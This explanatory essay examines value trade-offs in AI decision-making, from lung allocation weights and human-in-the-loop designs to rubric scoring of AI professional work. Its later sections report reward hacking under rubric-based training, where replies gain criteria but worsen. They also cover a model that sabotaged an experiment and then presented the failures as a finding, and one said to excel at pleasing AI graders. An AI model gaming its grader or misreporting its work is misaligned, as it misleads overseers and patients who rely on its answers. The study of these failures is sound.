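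Wang calls this the *resolution problem*. Current AI agents can't reconsider their aims in the way people can. Some programs adjust their own reward functions, but only within a framework that people designed for their own purposes. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) similarly argue that fully autonomous robots cannot create reasons by committing themselves in the way Chang believes people can.

It isn't clear that anyone should want software to have this ability. A clinic's program that could lower the weight it gives to survival might keep lowering it. The program would also be harder to understand, because its aims could change from one decision to the next. Wang thinks people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves even if software becomes able to make them. But Wang also suggests that if an AI agent were ever accountable for its choices, it could be accountable for a hard one only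 if it had resolved the choice rather than left it to chance. Most philosophers doubt that software can be accountable at all.

### Stopping to ask people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that software should recognise hard choices and let people settle them. She thinks the options themselves give no reason against tossing a coin when people are uncertain, when the options are incomparable or when the relevant concept is vague. When options are on a par, however, she thinks a coin toss is never acceptable on that basis, because people can commit themselves to one of them.

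She leads a project to build software of this kind. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, gives recruitment as one possible use. When two candidates are on a par, the system would alert the hiring committee, which would discuss which values matter most. Their answer would settle the choice and change how the software judges later candidates. The project was a one-year study with simplified models, so it can't show how well this would work in a real company or hospital.

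The clinic's committee might respond to the alert by committing itself to helping patients return home, and so choose B. In Wang's version of the software, that would rule out every survival weight of 1/3 or more, leaving a range from 0.2 to just under 1/3. Suppose the clinic later has to choose between a scheme that saves 30 more patients and one that adds 20 patients living independently and 20 whose wishes the staff follow. This was a hard choice under the original range, but the second scheme now scores higher at every remaining weight. The committee may not have meant to settle this later choice when it chose B, so the software should show it what else a commitment would change.

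Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, goes further than Chang and argues that AI cannot and should not make some choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number, and no single number can represent parity. Goodman also thinks that software can't learn what people value just by watching them choose, because a person may have no settled preference until they choose.

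Goodman's main example is fairness. A company that wants its hiring software to treat men and women fairly could require equal error rates or equal chances of a job offer, but it usually can't have both. He considers some of these definitions of fairness to be on a par, so somebody has to commit to one. He says that leaving that commitment to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable".

The argument shows a limit only on software that has a single objective. A set of scoring rules can represent a hard choice, as in Wang's jury. Wang also points out that Goodman covers only two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT appeared. The claim that software can't *commit* itself to a definition of fairness is harder to answer. But Goodman accepts that a company could avoid the problem by committing to a definition itself and giving it to the software.

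### Sentencing without a common unit

The legal scholar Allan McCay applies similar reasoning to lawyers and judges in LSJ's *Apples, oranges and interdisciplinary teams*. A judge sentencing an offender has to consider both how blameworthy the offender is and how much protection the public needs, and McCay says there is no common metric for the two. Developers could train software to copy past sentencing decisions, but he thinks a case unlike any earlier one might still need human judgement. He still expects AI to change legal work a great deal.

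Judges don't need a common unit when one offender is both more blameworthy and more dangerous than another, because a longer sentence is easy to justify. The difficult cases are those where blame and danger conflict, as with a severely ill offender who is hardly to blame but very likely to attack someone again. McCay's argument is strongest for these cases, and software could at least flag them for the judge.

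In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a summary of a 2025 article, McCay suggests a kind of Turing test for how well AI models handle conflicts between values with no common measure. A commenter on the summary objects that nearly every action might involve such a conflict, so anyone who took the idea seriously could never act. But judges pass sentence every day without a common unit. Even if neither of two sentences is better, a judge can choose either and give reasons for it. An examiner could mark a model on whether it noticed the conflict and gave relevant reasons, but not on whether it reached the one correct sentence, since there may not be one.

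### The case for fixed weights

Asking people takes time. A self-driving car can't hand control to a passenger whenever comfort conflicts with speed, and Wang agrees that trying would be dangerous. Wang says the same is probably true of trading, healthcare and military systems that have to act quickly. Delay is also a problem with donated lungs, because they deteriorate.

Discussing every hard choice would also take too much time. If survival's weight ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and the other two metrics share the rest equally, Wang's jury would classify all three pairs among A, B and C as hard choices. A waiting list of 300 patients contains 44,850 pairs. Even if only a small share were hard, no committee could discuss them all each time a donor died.

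People are also inconsistent. In the study of human and AI values, some participants changed their answer when the same two options appeared in a different order. If the staff on duty settled each hard choice, two patients with the same claim to a lung could get different decisions on different nights. Chang's design reduces this problem because the software applies each commitment to later cases. But each commitment also narrows the range of weights the software can use, so after enough of them it would behave much like software with fixed weights. The remaining difference is that the committee would have chosen those weights in response to real cases instead of all at once.

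Outsiders can also check published weights. Anyone can use OPTN's formulas to calculate how the new distance scale affects a patient 1,000 miles from a donor. The patients and doctors who object to the change know exactly how many points it took from whom. They could not know this if a coordinator had weighed distance against survival case by case. Coordinators who give lungs to patients out of order already do something similar. Publishing a weight doesn't make it reasonable, and the board overrode its own committee's doubts, though it had to do so openly.

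Wang also concedes that nobody expected older software to recognise hard choices. Banks have used algorithms to decide on mortgages for years, and it seems unfair to object to AI for a limitation it shares with them. Wang replies that AI agents are often more general and less closely supervised. That is a good reason to worry about an agent that runs much of a clinic with weights that it learned from old records and that nobody has seen. It is a much weaker objection to the lung score, a short list of formulas that a board, a committee and the public argue over before and after each change.

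For lungs, then, it is better to face the hard choice when setting the weights. The committee could use a range of weights to find out which trade-offs it can't settle, simulate the consequences and ask for comments before the board commits to one set. After that, the same weights should apply to every patient until the next review.

A choice that mainly affects one person is different. Pasquale's patient with heart failure isn't competing with anyone, and another patient with the same prospects can choose differently without unfairness to anyone. When software identifies a hard choice of this kind, it should leave the decision to the patient if there is time to ask.

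## How is the professional work of AI models scored?

The lung score uses a short list of formulas to make one kind of decision, but a general AI model might do work as different as answering a doctor's question and drafting a contract, so nobody could write one set of formulas for all of it. Developers instead score samples of the work. They may give points for each thing a good answer should contain, or ask experts which of two pieces of work is better. Both methods involve weighting different qualities of the work, but experts who pick the better piece don't have to write down their weights.

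### Points for each criterion

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how models reply in 5,000 conversations about health. For each conversation, doctors wrote a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging the reply. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test in Chinese, reports that 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets. The reply's score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the highest possible total. A model's overall score is its average across the conversations.

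Suppose a 60-year-old man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for an hour and asks whether an antacid would help. A rubric for this case might total 30 points.

| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | Yes | No |
| Explains how heart pain differs from heartburn | 6 | No | Yes |
| Asks about his medical history | 5 | No | Yes |
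| Explains what antacids do | 5 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | 47% | 67% |

Reply 2 scores higher, although it leaves out the advice that could save his life. The criterion for mentioning an ambulance would have to be worth more than 16 points to reverse the order, and the maximum is 10. If the doctor notices the problem, they could fix it by making the other criteria worth less, or by adding a criterion that subtracts 10 points if the reply doesn't mention an ambulance. With that added criterion, Reply 2 would score 33%.

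Averaging the scores adds weights that no doctor chose. Every conversation counts the same, so a question about mild sunburn matters as much as one about a heart attack. A 10-point criterion is also worth a third of the score on a 30-point rubric, but only a tenth on a 100-point rubric.

An average can also hide unreliable replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the best models doubled their average scores on HealthBench within a year, but that worst-case performance was a third lower than the average. OpenAI measured the worst case by taking the lowest-scoring of several replies to the same question, and a patient who asks once could get that reply.

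According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the model applies the criteria much as a doctor would, but not that the criteria cover everything important or that the points are right.

OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' conversations with a model. At least three doctors reviewed each case, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The scoring adjusts for the length of the reply, since length can influence automated graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 did better on this test than doctors with unlimited time and internet access. But the test scores written replies, and doesn't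 cover examining a patient or noticing that one is too frightened to explain what is wrong.

Some tests don't let a model make up for a serious failure by doing well elsewhere. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which a model works with simulated health records on 100 cases. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total, and the model gets credit for a case only if it passes every checkpoint in that case. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete only about half of the cases. This scoring is all-or-none, like the "textbook outcome" for colon surgery. It has the same weakness, because an incomplete note fails a case just as a dangerous prescription does.

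*ClinConsensus* instead gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but a reply can meet 10 without meeting the criterion about the ambulance.

### Choosing the better piece of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used expert rankings instead of rubrics in its main comparison. Experienced professionals helped create 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which would take an expert about seven hours each on average. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, taking over an hour per comparison. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

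An accountant who prefers a neat report with one small error to an accurate but messy one has weighed neatness against accuracy, but the win rate records only which report won. How experts weighed the two could have affected which model came first, because Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Experts who cared only about accuracy might have put GPT-5 first.

Patwardhan and colleagues recovered some of this information by sorting the experts' written reasons. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude most often lost because it hadn't followed the instructions. The researchers then wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its calculations and the layout of its files. The prompt removed the black squares that had appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. An employer who saw only the win rate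 couldn't tell how much of the increase came from better work and how much from better-looking documents.

Like the win ratio in drug trials, a win rate ignores how much better the winning work is, so it can produce the same kind of cycle. One model can beat human professionals more often than a second model does, yet lose to the second model in most direct comparisons.

Two experts judging the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders. Some of the disagreement between experts is probably error, which would average out with more graders, but some may come from different priorities, which would remain. If half of all accountants care most about accuracy and half about presentation, hiring more of them as graders will measure that split more precisely but won't show which half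 to side with.

The choice of tasks matters as well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often human judges found AI work on freelance projects at least as good as a paid professional's. The best rate rose from 2.5% when the test began to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, a much newer model than Claude Opus 4.1. But the projects included architecture, animation and 3D design, and the judges asked whether a paying client would accept the result. Neither 47.6% nor 15.8% is the share of all professional work that AI can do.

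### From a rubric to a reward

Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes a reply, a second model called the *judge* marks each criterion as met or not, and a formula turns the marks into a scalar reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_Ks_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

where K is the number of criteria, w is the weight of each one, and s is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely. Even if the reward hypothesis is true and some reward captures everything doctors want from a reply, this formula may not be that reward.

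Training can go wrong because the judge gives credit for criteria that a reply doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves something out, even if the judge makes no mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested for the second problem by training a model on medical questions with a strong judge. A panel of three leading AI models then compared its replies with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Its preference therefore reversed on at least 64% of questions.

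The same kind of judges gave both verdicts, so a difference in their ability can't explain the reversal. Doctors might still have disagreed with the panel about which replies were better.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that models trained for medical consultations met more of the rubric criteria, but their replies became less appropriate. In one case, the advice to seek emergency care first appeared two thousand characters into the reply. The reply can still earn credit for that advice under a rubric, even though a frightened patient might have stopped reading before reaching it.

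Two AI judges from different families compared replies from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. One judge preferred the untrained model's replies in about two-thirds of pairs, and the second judge preferred them in nearly all pairs. A judge from the same family as the one used in training found a smaller loss from training, so a developer who relied on it would underestimate the loss.

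The order and brevity of the advice had too little effect on the reward. The omitted-attribute theorem describes this kind of harm, though a model writing replies has far less freedom than the program in the theorem.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step to make the reward harder to exploit, much as Manheim suggests choosing among measures at random. To check for exploitation, the researchers grade the model's replies every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and record how often the training judge counts a criterion as met when the stronger one doesn't. This can show that the training judge is too lenient, but it can't detect a criterion missing from the rubric, because both judges use the same one. Leaving out other criteria doesn't add the missing one either.

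Some researchers therefore change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs its defects before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. This revision is like updating a proxy before a program has changed too much. People still have to read a sample of replies without the rubric, and for medical advice those readers should include doctors.

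### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

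Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the leading models in that round, each met an average of 65% of the rubric items. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing an employee, since they may have met the easier items. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Work like this can earn points for its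 code and presentation and still reach a worthless conclusion.

Models can tie on an index because their strengths in different fields cancel out. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee separated the index by field for two earlier models.

| Version of the index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

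GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but a company that needed a model for programming had reason to choose Fable 5.1. Medicare's star ratings create the same difficulty for a patient who needs a particular operation, because the hospital with the most stars may not be the best at that operation.

An index can also miss abilities that few benchmarks test. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. In October, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's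 impression, but it could help explain why the model tied on the index but fell behind when people graded its work.

Other indexes rank the two models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its poor results in software engineering. The researchers chose 11 fields in which they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and law. They deliberately left out government and real estate, giving them a weight of zero. GDPval's designers started from the sectors that contribute most to the American economy and gave each of their 44 occupations the same number of tasks. The two selections suit different purposes, and perhaps neither suits someone hiring for a single job.

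Epoch's hand-graded score averages a small number of tasks from one research organisation, so a few bad results could account for much of the 17-point gap. It gives little reason to think that Fable 5.2 would be better than GPT-6.2 Astra at advising patients or reviewing contracts. The composite score also doesn't show which items each model failed, which a hospital would need to know.

An index works better for tracking progress. Mantell and Stewart use a cybersecurity version to estimate that the best models with downloadable weights are six to seven months behind the best closed ones. That comparison requires a common scale but no pass mark. An employer could also use an index to shortlist models, because a model far behind on most benchmarks is unlikely to be the best at a particular job.

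To decide whether a model is fit for a job, an employer needs a standard for each task and has to check the model's work against it. Epoch did this with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates chart-making in its own work.
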